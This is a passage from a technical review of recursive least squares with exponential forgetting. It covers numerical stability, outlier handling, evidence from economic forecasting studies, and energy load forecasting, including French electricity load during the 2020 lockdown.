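Each step adds new rounding errors, so the total depends on how quickly the old ones fade. Liavas and Regalia (1999), in *On the Numerical Stability and Accuracy of the Conventional Recursive Least Squares*, find that errors accumulate more when λ is very close to 1. They also derive the precision that guarantees bounded errors and a positive definite P, provided the regressors are persistently exciting. In their simulations with 20-bit precision, the errors stayed within the predicted limit. With 11 bits, the errors looked stable for a while, then suddenly became very large when P lost positive definiteness. The algorithm recovered, but it could fail this way again. Double precision has 53 bits, so a forecaster with informative data is unlikely to encounter this failure.

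Square-root methods prevent the loss of positive definiteness by storing a triangular matrix U with U′U = R. Whatever rounding does to U, U′U is symmetric and x′U′Ux is the squared length of Ux, which can't be negative. The condition number of U is also only the square root of that of R, so a condition number of 10¹² becomes 10⁶. In the QR version, each update works as follows:

1. Multiply U by √λ and add x′ as an extra row at the bottom.
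2. Rotate the rows to make the matrix triangular again. Rotations don't change the sums of squares and products, so the new U′U is λR + xx′.
3. Apply the same steps to a column z that carries the outcomes, with y as its new entry, and solve Uβ = z from the bottom row upwards.

The computation is still of order p². In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Round-Off Propagation in Different Kalman Filter Implementations*, Verhaegen and Van Dooren (1986) compared the conventional form of the closely related Kalman filter with three square-root forms and warned that the conventional form may become completely unreliable.

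When R has no inverse, Osogami uses a generalized inverse and reports that two choices between mathematically equivalent formulas improved its accuracy by a factor of up to 10²⁰. Another way to improve accuracy is to keep R alongside P and occasionally replace P with P + (I − PR)P, as *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates* does. This works if P is already close to the inverse of R. With only ten coefficients, the easiest solution is to store R and X′y and solve the normal equations every hour.

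These methods represent a nearly empty R more accurately, but they don't fix windup, so the first autumn reading still gets almost all the weight.

### Outliers

Suppose a faulty meter gives one reading 50 kW too high, and the model contains only a constant. The error raises an equally weighted mean of 2,000 hourly readings by 0.025 kW. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.99, it raises the estimate by 0.5 kW, 20 times as much.

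The effect also fades faster with forgetting. After about 13 days, the outlier affects the discounted mean less than the equally weighted one. Exponential forgetting never removes an outlier completely, which Stotsky objects to, but at this λ the effect remaining after 30 days is a negligible 0.0004 kW.

In a regression, the damage from a bad reading also depends on the regressors. The gain is P(t)x, so a bad reading on an unusually cold night moves the slope more than one on a typical night. A meter fault does the most damage just after a long period of uninformative data, when P(t) is large.

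A common protection is to clip the error before updating the coefficients. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 kW and the limit is three standard deviations, the program treats any error above 1.5 kW as 1.5 kW. The faulty reading then moves the mean by 0.015 kW instead of 0.5 kW.

Clipping slows the estimate's response to a lasting change. Suppose demand jumps by 5 kW and stays there, with no noise. Ordinary forgetting with λ = 0.99 brings the estimate within 0.5 kW of the new level in 229 hours. With clipping, the estimate can rise by only 0.015 kW an hour at first, so it takes about 340 hours, and the total squared error during the recovery more than doubles.

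The program can respond to a break sooner by turning clipping off after several large errors in a row with the same sign. This delays the response by only a few hours, but a meter stuck at a high value produces the same pattern. Physical limits help to separate the two cases. If the building's heating system can deliver at most 12 kW, a reading of 55 kW must be a fault, and the program can discard it without risk of missing a break. It should then also skip the update of P, because discounting old data without adding new data leads to windup.

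## Does discounting old data improve economic forecasts?

Discounting old data makes some economic forecasts more accurate and others much worse. Economists have few observations to spare, since fifty years of quarterly figures give only 200 data points. They also rarely know whether or when a relationship changed. Compared with equal weights, a forgetting factor of 0.95 cut the error for a typical UK series by about 4%, but raised it by about 5% for a typical US series in the 1970s and 1980s. Discounting did worse still in larger models.

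Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) treat expanding windows, rolling windows, post-break windows and discounted least squares as weighted least squares with different weights. We can therefore start with the best weights for a forecaster who knows exactly what changed, then see how much of the gain in forecast accuracy remains for one who doesn't.

### The best weights after a single break

Suppose a series has a constant mean for n₁ observations, then the mean jumps by d noise standard deviations and stays at the new level. Let W be the total weight on the old observations. In units of the noise variance,

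MSFE = 1 + d²W² + Σw².

The second term is the squared bias from the old data, and the third is the noise in the weighted average. Adding a little weight to a new observation raises the MSFE at a rate of 2w_new. Adding it to an old one raises the MSFE at a rate of 2w_old + 2d²W. At the best weights these rates are equal, and W is n₁ × w_old, so

w_new = (1 + n₁d²) × w_old.

This formula doesn't depend on an old observation's age, because every observation from before the break is wrong by the same amount. The best weights therefore form a step, with one value before the break and another after it, rather than the exponential decline that suits drift. Pesaran and colleagues derive these weights and show that the minimum MSFE after a break is 1 + w_new.

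With 95 old observations, 5 new ones and a jump of one standard deviation, each new observation gets 16.7% of the weight and each old one gets 0.17%, so the old observations together get 16.5%. Their share rises to 43% for a jump of half a standard deviation and falls to 5% for a jump of two. Data from before a small break therefore remain useful, even to a forecaster who knows exactly when the break happened.

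The table gives the MSFE relative to equal weights for these 100 observations. The first three rows are from Pesaran and colleagues, and the last two come from putting exponential weights into the formula above.

| Weights | Jump of 0.5 | Jump of 1 | Jump of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best step | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Only the 5 new observations | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Average over windows of 5 to 100 observations | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
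| Forgetting, λ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Forgetting, best λ for each jump | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

With λ = 0.95, the old observations still have 77% of the weight after five steps, so the forecast misses most of the possible gain. The best values of λ for the three jumps are 0.85, 0.74 and 0.64, and they perform almost as well as the best step. As with drift, the speed of forgetting matters much more than the shape of the weights. But if the mean hasn't moved, λ = 0.74 gives an MSFE 14% higher than equal weights do.

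After two breaks, the best forecast may not give the newest data the most weight. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 observations in which the mean starts half a standard deviation below its current level, rises to 1.5 standard deviations above it after 30 observations, and reaches its current level after 60. The best weights are 1.36% for each of the oldest observations, 0.46% for each in the middle and 1.13% for each of the newest. The oldest observations are too low and the middle ones too high, so their biases partly cancel. No forgetting factor can produce these weights, but a forecaster would need to know the sizes of both breaks to use the weights.

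The best weights also depend on changes in the noise. If the coefficients stay the same but the standard deviation of the noise falls to a third of its earlier value, old observations should get a ninth of the weight of new ones. If the noise increases instead, old observations should get more weight than new ones. Forgetting can therefore improve forecasts after an economy becomes calmer, even if no relationship has changed, and worsen them at the start of a turbulent period.

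### When the date of the break is unknown

Forecasters can estimate the break date from the data or average over many possible dates. In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick fit the same model to windows of different lengths, all ending with the latest observation, and average the forecasts. They prove that, for a mean with one break, this average has less bias than the longest window's forecast. It can be noisier, so the MSFE falls only if the break is large enough.

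In one set of simulations with 100 observations, averaging beat a forecast that used only data after the estimated break, for breaks of up to 0.75 noise standard deviations. Its mean squared forecast error was lower by 0.11 to 0.16 times the noise variance. For a break of one standard deviation, the forecast that used only data after the estimated break was better.

Pesaran and colleagues average the best weights directly. If a large break occurred after a fraction b of the sample, the best weights are close to zero before it and 1/(T(1−b)) after it, where T is the number of observations. An observation at a fraction a of the sample gets weight only if the break came earlier. If all dates are equally likely, its average weight is

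(1/T) × ∫ 1/(1−b) db from 0 to a = −log(1−a)/T.

The weights do not depend on the size of the break. With 100 observations, the newest gets about 4.5% of the weight and the one halfway through the sample gets 0.7%. In a model with only a constant, averaging forecasts from estimation windows of every length gives almost the same weights.

The next table shows the MSFEs of these weights, again relative to equal weights, in simulations where the break came before the last 5 of 100 observations.

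| Method | Jump of 0.5 | Jump of 1 | Jump of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the date, use only later data | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Estimate the date and size, use the step | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Treat every date as equally likely | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Assume a break in the last quarter of the sample | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Exponential smoothing, estimated λ | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

For a small break, estimating its date turns a 10% gain into a 2% loss. For a large break, the estimated date is accurate enough to be well worth using. Knowing only that the break was recent recovers much of the gain, so a forecaster who knows about a new tax or a change in monetary policy should use that information. Exponential smoothing with an estimated λ does poorly for small breaks because discounting old data has no benefit over the 95 observations before the break.

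These methods have less room to improve forecasts of financial returns. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures contracts for 20 stock indices, with data up to November 2008. They compared each method with using only data after the last estimated break. The average RMSE ratio was 0.970 with equal weights, 0.968 with averaging over windows, 0.969 with λ = 0.99 and 0.972 with λ = 0.95. The choice of weights hardly matters because most of the variation in weekly returns is unpredictable, but using only data after the estimated break still raised the error by about 3%.

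### Breaks that keep happening

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, study a mean that jumps at random times and stays at each new level until the next jump. The jumps accumulate, so over a long period the mean behaves like a random walk. Let q be the average variance that the jumps add per step. Their four theorems describe how the MSFE behaves in a long series:

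- With equal weights on T observations, it grows like qT/3.
- With a rolling window of m observations, it grows like qm/3 as the window gets longer.
- With an average over windows of every length, it grows like 7qT/54, which is 39% of the rate for equal weights.
- With exponential weights, it stays below a fixed limit.

Exponential forgetting therefore ranks first, followed by the rolling window, window averaging and equal weights. Its lead over the rolling window is partly due to the theorems' assumption that the window grows while λ stays fixed. A fixed-length window would also have a bounded error.

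The ranking changes in the second process, where each break draws a new mean around the same centre, regardless of the previous mean. Eklund and colleagues conclude that exponential forgetting is the worst of the four methods in this case. The other three average more and more data, so their estimates converge on the centre, while the noise in the exponential forgetting estimate doesn't shrink.

This conclusion is too strong because the calculation treats the next level as unrelated to recent observations, which is true only if the level changes at every step. Suppose levels last 100 steps on average and their variance around the centre equals the noise variance. In a long series, λ = 0.95 gives an MSFE of 1.20 times the noise variance, compared with 2.00 times for equal weights, because recent observations usually share the next observation's level.

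Simulations in the same paper support the same conclusion. When the intercept of a small regression took a new value between −2 and 2 about once every 100 steps, λ = 0.95 gave an RMSE 18% lower than equal weights did. When the intercept took a new value between −0.4 and 0.4 about once every 10 steps, the RMSE was 3% higher. Discounting is less accurate than equal weighting under this process when the intercept's values are close together or change often.

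### One break in a small regression

Eklund and colleagues also simulated a regression of a series on its own previous value. Forecasting began after 100 observations, the coefficient changed at observation 110, and forecasting ended at observation 150. One of their methods, monitoring, tests for a break each period. After detecting one, it gradually moves from the full-sample forecast to one based only on new data. The table shows RMSEs relative to equal weights, with the paper's decay rates converted to forgetting factors.

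| Method | −0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | No change, at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy forgetting (average of forecasts with λ = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7) | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Rolling window of 20 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Average over windows | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Monitoring, with a 20-period transition | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

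The first change is very large, because the series goes from tending to reverse itself every period to persisting. Heavy forgetting forecasts best after that change, but it forecasts worse than equal weights after the more ordinary change from 0.2 to 0.6. Forgetting with λ = 0.95 gains 5% after the ordinary change and loses 4% if nothing changes, so a forecaster would need to think a break about as likely as not to justify using it. Averaging over windows gains almost as much and loses only 1% if nothing changes. Monitoring is safe mainly because it rarely changes the forecast by much.

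### Results for 191 economic series

Eklund and colleagues then applied the methods to 94 UK series and 97 US series, including output, prices, employment and interest rates. They again regressed each series on its previous value. The table gives the median RMSE across the series, relative to equal weights.

| Forecast period | λ = 0.95 | Heavy forgetting | Window of 40 quarters | Average over windows |
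|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1992–1999 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| UK, 2000–2008 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| US, 1975–1986 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| US, 1986–1997 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| US, 1998–2008 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

Discounting old data worked much better for the UK series than for the US series. In the UK from 2000, λ = 0.95 was significantly better than equal weights for 19 series and significantly worse for one. In the US from 1975 to 1986, it was significantly worse for nine series and better for none. Tests found breaks in 33 of the 94 UK series but only 6 of the 97 US series, which fits this pattern. But the tests used the whole sample, so a forecaster could not have used their results at the time to decide where to discount.

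Heavy forgetting was less accurate than equal weights for the typical series in every period, and for some series it was far worse. For the non-borrowed reserves of US banks from 1998 to 2008, its RMSE was nearly 16 times that of equal weights. With λ = 0.95 the ratio was 2.4, while averaging over windows reduced the error by 28%. But for US employment in natural resources and mining, heavy forgetting cut the RMSE by two thirds. Because a few series can strongly affect the mean, the medians are a better guide.

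Averaging over windows had the lowest or nearly the lowest median in four of the five periods. It's a sensible default for someone who must use one method on many series. But its advantage over λ = 0.95 is only about one percentage point in most periods, and it needs a separate fit for every window.

### The case against discounting in larger models

Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities*, found that discounted least squares and fixed rolling windows "consistently rank among the worst" of the methods they tested. A VAR, or vector autoregression, is a set of regressions in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Each of their VARs included a measure of US output, a measure of inflation and a short-term interest rate.

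Clark and McCracken built 18 versions of this model from different measures and tried 86 forecasting methods on each. They forecast the current quarter, the next quarter and a year ahead from 1970 to 2005. For output and most price measures, they used the figures available at the time instead of later revisions. They set λ to 0.99 for output and 0.95 for inflation and interest rates, and used rolling windows of 60 quarters.

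The benchmark was a simple model that forecast each variable from its own past. In a comparison of 27 of the methods, the average RMSE was 3% above this benchmark for a VAR with four lags and equal weights, and roughly 15% above it for discounted least squares. In every case, a VAR fitted to a rolling window was less accurate on average than the same VAR fitted to all the data.

The number of coefficients explains much of this. Each equation in a VAR with three variables and four lags has 13 coefficients, including the constant, compared with two in the regressions of Eklund and colleagues. With λ = 0.95, the estimates are roughly as noisy as those from 39 equally weighted observations. By the usual approximation, this noise raises the expected squared error by a fraction of 2/39 with two coefficients and 13/39 with 13, so the RMSE rises by 2.5% in the small model and 15% in the large one.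 With equal weights on 120 quarters, the RMSE of the large model rises by only 5%. The approximation understates the increases when the memory is this short, but the gap between the two models is still large.

The output equation had a longer memory, which should have made its coefficients less noisy. However, the VAR produces year-ahead forecasts by feeding its earlier forecasts back into all three equations, so noise in the inflation and interest-rate coefficients also affects the output forecasts.

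The size of change needed before discounting improves forecasts depends on the number of coefficients. If only the last five of 100 observations follow a break that changes the forecast by d noise standard deviations, using λ = 0.95 instead of equal weights reduces the squared bias by 0.306d² and adds about 0.016 per coefficient to the variance, both in units of the noise variance. Discounting therefore helps if d is above 0.23 with one coefficient, or above 0.82 with 13. Many economic changes are probably between these two values, so after the same break, discounting can improve forecasts from a small model and worsen those from a large one.

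Several methods that adapted to change but also controlled the noise did well. Bayesian VARs, which pull their coefficients towards values chosen in advance, ranked among the better methods, including versions whose coefficients followed slow random walks. The best of the 27 methods compared averaged the benchmark forecast with one from a VAR that measured inflation and interest rates relative to an exponentially smoothed trend in inflation, and its average RMSE was 6% below the benchmark's. This VAR discounts old data only to estimate the inflation trend and weights observations equally when estimating its coefficients.

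Trying to estimate when the breaks occurred was less reliable. A VAR that allowed up to two breaks in its intercepts beat the benchmark by as much as 25% in year-ahead forecasts of one output measure from 1970 to 1984. From 1985 to 2005, its year-ahead output forecasts had errors 60% larger than the benchmark's. The economy was also calmer in the later period, and simple forecasts were harder to beat.

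Clark and McCracken tried only one pair of discount factors, and they acknowledge that discounted least squares might do better with other settings. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against discounting old data heavily in a model with many coefficients than against discounting in general.

A companion paper, *Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities* (Clark and McCracken, 2007), compared ways of combining 50 such forecasts. Simple averages were consistently among the best, while combinations with weights from an ordinary regression were among the worst. Those weights are also coefficients, and estimating 50 of them from a short record of past forecasts adds more noise.

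### Choosing λ from a short record

Pesaran and colleagues tested how well a forecaster can choose the forgetting factor λ from a short record of past errors. Their simulations used a single regressor whose coefficient changed before the last 5% of the sample. They tried 99 values of λ between 0.01 and 0.99 and kept the one with the lowest squared error over the last 25 observations.

For a break of half a noise standard deviation, the resulting mean squared forecast error relative to equal weights was 1.31 with 50 observations, 1.12 with 100 and 1.02 with 200. For a break of two standard deviations, the ratios were 0.99, 0.77 and 0.56. Longer samples helped partly because they had more observations after the break, ten out of 200 versus two or three out of 50.

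The same researchers forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from the slope of the yield curve, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. The data began in 1979 and the forecasts ran from 1994 to 2009. They chose a forgetting factor for each country from 40 past forecasts, then repeated the forecasts with the average of the nine factors. The table shows MSFEs relative to equal weights, averaged across countries in proportion to the size of their economies.

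| Method | Next quarter | Next four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, λ chosen for each country | 2.61 | 1.30 |
| Forgetting, average λ | 0.88 | 1.45 |
| Weights that treat every break date as equally likely | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Only data after the estimated break | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Average over windows | 0.99 | 1.01 |

In forecasts for the next quarter, changing only the forgetting factor, λ, turned the worst method into the best. Forty errors were evidently too few to choose a separate λ for each country, and averaging the nine chosen values removed much of the noise. But the average λ failed for growth over four quarters, so averaging doesn't guarantee a good value.

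The very poor results for individual countries may come partly from the recursion itself. In the version that Pesaran and colleagues print, the correction depends on the information matrix from before the latest observation. With λ = 0.7 and one regressor, a regressor value three times its usual size would correct 270% of the forecast error, far overshooting the observation, whereas standard RLS would correct 79%. The country results are therefore weaker evidence against standard RLS than they first appear.

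The weights based on unknown break dates did better than averaging over windows, although the two methods are almost identical for a simple mean. In a regression, the slope in the shortest windows is estimated from a handful of observations, which probably makes their forecasts very noisy. The weighted regression estimates a single slope from all the data.

These results also depend heavily on the financial crisis. Only 12 of the 64 quarterly forecasts were for 2007 to 2009, but they accounted for about 55% of the total squared error with equal weights. From 2001 to 2006, forgetting with the average λ was 6% worse than equal weights for the next quarter, and its MSFE for growth over four quarters was three times that of equal weights.

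## Updating energy forecasts with every observation

An hourly meter produces 200 readings in just over eight days, as many as fifty years of quarterly economic figures. Energy forecasters can therefore discount last month's data and still have enough left to estimate a dozen coefficients. Danish researchers have made this discounting a standard routine, but neither their software package's worked example nor their study of supermarket refrigeration compares it with equal weights. In a test on French electricity load that did make this comparison, coefficients that kept adapting cut the RMSE by 41%. Three quarters of the reduction in squared error came from the eight weeks of the first COVID-19 lockdown.

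### The onlineforecast routine

The package by Bacher and colleagues divides the work by how often it has to happen:

1. At the start, the forecaster chooses the inputs and their transformations, such as a filter for temperature and Fourier terms for the hour of the day.
2. Every hour, the program transforms the latest weather forecasts, updates one regression per horizon by RLS, and issues a new forecast for every horizon.
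3. Every week or so, when the computer has time to spare, it replays past data to retune the forgetting factor and the filter constants.

With horizons up to 36 hours, each hour of demand gets 36 successive forecasts, all from different regressions.

The package can also help choose inputs. It tries adding or removing one input, Fourier pair or spline knot at a time. For each candidate model, it retunes the settings and computes the RMSE. It keeps the best candidate and repeats the search until no change lowers the RMSE. Bacher and colleagues warn against using this search with LS, because the package scores LS in-sample and the search would overfit.

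Bacher and colleagues conclude in their preprint that "in most settings the RLS is preferable". They dropped this sentence from the published version but kept the reasons for it. The advantages they cite have different sources, and a forecaster can get each one without RLS.

| Advantage | Where it comes from | Another way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Each update takes only a few operations | Recursion | Refit every hour, which is slower but usually affordable |
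| The coefficients follow wear, dirt on solar panels and new tenants | Discounting | Refit a weighted regression or a rolling window |
| Overfitting is less of a problem when choosing a model | Out-of-sample scoring | Refit on an expanding window, or hold back test data |

The last row needs some care because, with λ below 1, RLS has fewer effective observations per coefficient than LS, so its coefficients fit the noise more closely. Out-of-sample scoring doesn't prevent this, but it includes the resulting errors, so the forecaster can see when an extra input makes the forecasts worse.

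The paper's worked example doesn't test whether RLS forecasts better than LS. The preprint fits the same building's heat demand by LS and then by RLS, but doesn't print their scores side by side. The published version uses only LS. The model also has no daily curve, and its one-hour errors show a clear daily pattern. A comparison using this model would partly measure how well forgetting makes up for the missing curve.

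### A supermarket's refrigeration

*Load Forecasting of Supermarket Refrigeration* applies the same approach to the compressors of a supermarket in a Danish village. The data cover 2,208 hours from May to July 2012, and the forecasts run up to 42 hours ahead. The load is higher during opening hours, mainly because insulating covers go over the open cabinets at night. The model therefore has a separate constant and temperature slope for open and closed hours. It also has one daily curve for workdays and another for weekends, each with ten Fourier pairs, for a total of 44 coefficients in the model.

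The researchers tuned λ separately for each horizon. The best value was about 0.995 at a one-hour horizon and rose to about 0.9965 as the horizon lengthened to a few hours. An observation's weight halves in about six days at the lower value and eight days at the higher one. With λ = 0.995, the estimates are about as noisy as those from 399 equally weighted hours, so by the usual approximation, estimating 44 coefficients adds 11% to the expected squared error. The weekend curve is estimated from less data than this suggests, because the most recent weekend carries 57% of the total weight on weekend observations.

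The one-hour errors were correlated, and the researchers removed the correlation by regressing each error on those from 1, 2 and 24 hours earlier. A smaller λ can partly substitute for such a correction at short horizons, which may be why the best λ was lowest there. A λ of 0.995 is therefore not proof that the refrigeration system was changing.

The study plots its RMSEs as curves without giving numerical values. All three models it compares use forgetting, so the comparison can't show what forgetting contributes. Replacing fixed opening hours with hours inferred from the fitted daily curve clearly reduced the errors. Some of that gain may be due to a poor choice of fixed hours, since the model used 8 to 21 although the plots had suggested that the daytime load lasted from 7 to 22.

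Replacing the straight line for temperature with a spline helped most at horizons beyond 25 hours. The researchers explain that a daily curve that keeps adapting can absorb some of the curvature at horizons under 24 hours, but not at longer ones. The gain is slightly overstated, because they fitted the spline to the whole summer, including hours that came after the forecasts.

### Correcting seven forecasts of French load

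Wang and colleagues tested many forgetting factors on the same inputs and days. They forecast France's average electricity load one day ahead for 746 days, from 1 January 2019 to 15 January 2021. The lockdown from 17 March to 11 May 2020 covered 56 of those days.

They started with seven forecasting models:

- the previous day's load;
- a ridge regression;
- an additive model;
- two ensembles of decision trees, XGBoost and LightGBM;
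- two neural networks.

They trained the models on data from 2012 to 2018 and then left them unchanged. This makes the effect of later corrections easy to see, although a real forecaster would probably retrain the models from time to time.

The first layer of their method is a set of discounted regressions, each of which predicts the load from a constant and the seven forecasts. If z₁ to z₇ are the forecasts, a regression gives

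corrected forecast = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β₇z₇,

and RLS updates the eight coefficients every day. There are 16 such regressions, and they differ only in λ. Fifteen have memory lengths from 20 to 5,000 days, each about 1.5 times the one before, and the last has λ = 1. They learn only from the test period, starting in January 2019. For the first 12 days, each one simply gives the average of the seven forecasts.

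The regressions can correct an error that all seven models share. Suppose the models forecast between 55,000 and 58,000 MW, but a lockdown has cut the load to 50,000 MW. A weighted average of the seven forecasts can't be below 55,000 MW, but a regression can forecast 50,000 MW with a lower constant or with coefficients that sum to less than 1.

### Weighting the forecasts by past errors

The second layer combines all 23 forecasts, the seven original ones and the 16 corrected ones. It uses a rule called MLpol, which keeps a running score for each. After each day, a forecast f gains

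2 × (combined forecast − outcome) × (combined forecast − f).

This is positive if moving the combined forecast towards f would have brought it closer to the outcome. The next day's weights are proportional to the scores, with negative scores counted as zero. If no score is positive, all the forecasts get equal weight.

For example, suppose only two forecasts have positive scores, 10 million and 30 million, so their weights are 25% and 75%. The forecasts are 49,000 and 53,000 MW, so the combined forecast is 52,000 MW. The outcome is 50,000 MW. The lower forecast's score rises by 2 × 2,000 × 3,000 = 12 million, and the higher one's falls by 4 million. The scores are now 22 million and 26 million, so the weights become 46% and 54%.

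The rule has no learning rate to tune and doesn't discount old scores, but large errors change the scores quickly. Together, the five trained models other than the ridge regression averaged 41.3% of the weight before the lockdown and 2.4% during it. The 16 regressions had 87.9% during the lockdown, half of it on those with λ below 0.99. The weight on the previous day's load, which adjusts to any new level within a day, rose from 0.5% to 9.7%.

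### The error bound

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the method's total squared error that requires no probability model. They first compare a single discounted regression with any sequence of coefficients that someone could choose in hindsight, including one that changes every day. Let d be the number of coefficients, here eight, T the number of forecasts and h the memory length. Let V be the total distance that the hindsight coefficients move over the whole period. Leaving out smaller terms,

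total squared error ≤ total squared error of the hindsight coefficients + C₁dT/h + C₂hV,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the size of the data and the coefficients.

The proof starts from an exact identity for one step. Let β be the regression's coefficients before the outcome arrives, and u the hindsight coefficients. Measure the distance between them as (β − u)′R(β − u), using the information matrix R. Then

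squared error with β − squared error with u = λ × old distance − new distance + e² × x′P(t)x.

If u never moved, the distances would largely cancel when summed over all the steps, leaving mainly the last term, which leads to dT/h over T steps. Once R has settled, each new xx′ replaces on average the (1−λ)R that forgetting removed, so x′P(t)x averages d(1−λ), or d/h, per step. The dT/h arises from estimating d coefficients with a limited memory.

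The term with V appears because u moves. Each move can increase the distance by an amount proportional to R. Since R can grow only in proportion to h, each move can increase the distance more when the memory is long.

This is the same trade-off between noise and lag as in the random-walk formula. The sum of the two terms is smallest when h is proportional to √(dT/V), and the minimum is proportional to √(dTV). Nobody knows V in advance, so the method runs many memory lengths at once. If the memories are spaced by a factor of 1.5 and the ideal memory is between 20 and 5,000 days, the closest one gives a sum at most about 2% above the minimum.

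The full method's total squared error is at most an overhead for combining 23 forecasts plus the smaller of the best original model's total squared error and the limit for a discounted regression with the best λ on the list. The overhead is proportional to √(23T), where T is the number of days, so its average per day shrinks as the series gets longer.

The limit is far too loose to predict the error. The constant C₁ is 2D², where D must exceed the highest load. Even if D were only 50,000 MW, the first term would be about 6 billion MW² at the longest memory, while the method's actual total squared error over the 746 days was 0.32 billion MW². The proof also assumes that the regression coefficients stay bounded, which forgetting alone doesn't guarantee because of windup. Wang and colleagues checked afterwards and found that the coefficients on the seven forecasts stayed small.

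### Results through the lockdown

The table gives the RMSEs in megawatts.

| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown (249 days) | All 746 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, the best single model | 946.6 | 3,201.3 | 1,076.2 | 1,298.3 |
| Seven models, weighted by past errors | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
| One regression, λ = 1 | 736.7 | 3,212.4 | 878.5 | 1,163.2 |
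| One regression, best λ in hindsight (0.9986) | 657.9 | 1,168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
| 16 regressions, weighted by past errors | 653.9 | 1,073.6 | 584.1 | 673.2 |
| Full method | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |

The full method's error is 34.7% lower than that of the seven weighted models. The lockdown has a large effect on this figure, because it made up 7.5% of the days but 45% of the weighted models' total squared error. Without the lockdown, the reduction is about 22%. In 2018, an ordinary year that Wang and colleagues used to tune one setting, the reduction was 4%.

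The best single λ was 0.9990 before the lockdown, 0.9773 during it and 0.9997 afterwards. Using 0.9997 during the lockdown would have raised the RMSE by 37% compared with 0.9773. Using 0.9773 in the calmer periods would have raised the RMSE by 8% before the lockdown and 15% after it, compared with the best value for each.

Even so, combining many forgetting factors improved the forecasts much less than using one reasonable value did. The full method beat the best single λ by only 4.6%. Wang and colleagues resampled blocks of consecutive days to estimate the uncertainty, and the 95% interval for this difference ran from −2.5 to 56.7 MW. But nobody could have known in January 2019 that 0.9986 would be the best value. The full method set its weights using only past errors, and it still did slightly better than switching between the three best values at the right dates, which would have given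 an error of 662.8 MW.

### How much forgetting contributes

The regression with λ = 1 uses the same inputs and days as the others, so comparing them appears to isolate the effect of forgetting. The RMSE was 1,163.2 MW with λ = 1, compared with 687.5 MW for λ = 0.9986 and 751.4 MW for λ = 0.95, the worst value below 1. New data alone were not enough, since the regression with λ = 1 also updated every day and did no better during the lockdown than the unchanged additive model.

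However, the regressions differ both in λ and in a small number that the program adds to every diagonal entry of P after each update, to keep the calculation stable and the coefficients responsive. This number, 10⁻⁸ × (1−λ), is zero when λ = 1. In terms of the Kalman filter, adding it amounts to assuming that every coefficient also takes a small random step each day.

When λ is close to 1, this addition seems to matter more than forgetting. With λ = 0.9998, data from the first day still have 92% of their weight when the lockdown begins, so forgetting alone would give almost the same coefficients as equal weights. Yet the RMSE during the lockdown was 1,446 MW with λ = 0.9998 and 3,212 MW with λ = 1.

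A rough calculation shows how a tiny number can have such a large effect. For λ = 0.9998 the added number is 2 × 10⁻¹². If each of the seven forecasts is 50,000 MW, random steps of that variance in their coefficients move the corrected forecast by a variance of

7 × 50,000² × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 0.035

per day, in units of the noise variance. By Muth's condition for a drifting mean, the best λ for that much drift is about 0.83. The regression therefore corrects its overall level with a memory of about six days, although its nominal memory is 5,000.

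Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the addition changes the effective memory, and they treat 1/(1−λ) as an index of speed, not a number of days. The three best values of λ show that faster correction helped during the lockdown and slower correction outside it, but not that a forecaster needs a memory of 3,000 days in calm periods. Ordinary RLS with their λ of 0.9997 would hardly adapt at all.

The comparison with λ = 1 is therefore good evidence for letting the coefficients keep changing, whether through forgetting or added uncertainty, but weaker evidence for exponential forgetting in particular. A run without the added uncertainty would separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues did try adding much less uncertainty on the 2018 data, and the forecasts got worse.

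### Other ways to adapt

Wang and colleagues tested three variants of the Kalman filter that estimate the speed of drift as they go, which would remove the need for a list of forgetting factors. They tuned each on 2018 data and combined it with the seven models by the same weighting rule. The overall RMSEs were 680.5, 708.7 and 722.8 MW, compared with 655.8 MW for the full method. All three differences were larger than expected from chance, based on resampling. During the lockdown alone, none of the differences exceeded that level, because 56 days are too few to separate methods this similar.

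The variant with an error of 708.7 MW runs several Kalman filters with different drift variances and averages them according to how well each explains the latest data. Its weights shifted quickly in response to the lockdown. The weight on the middle drift variance rose to 53% on 17 March, the first day, from about 20% three days earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that this variant did worse because it passes on only one averaged forecast, so the weighting rule has fewer forecasts to work with. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

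Wang and colleagues also tested TabICL, a neural network pretrained on many tables of data that forecasts directly from a table of past examples. With examples only up to 2018, its RMSE was 1,482.3 MW. Adding each new day to the table cut this to 1,036.2 MW, but the error during the lockdown was still 2,944 MW, 2.7 times that of the full method. The few weeks of lockdown data were a small share of a table that also held more than eight years of earlier data.

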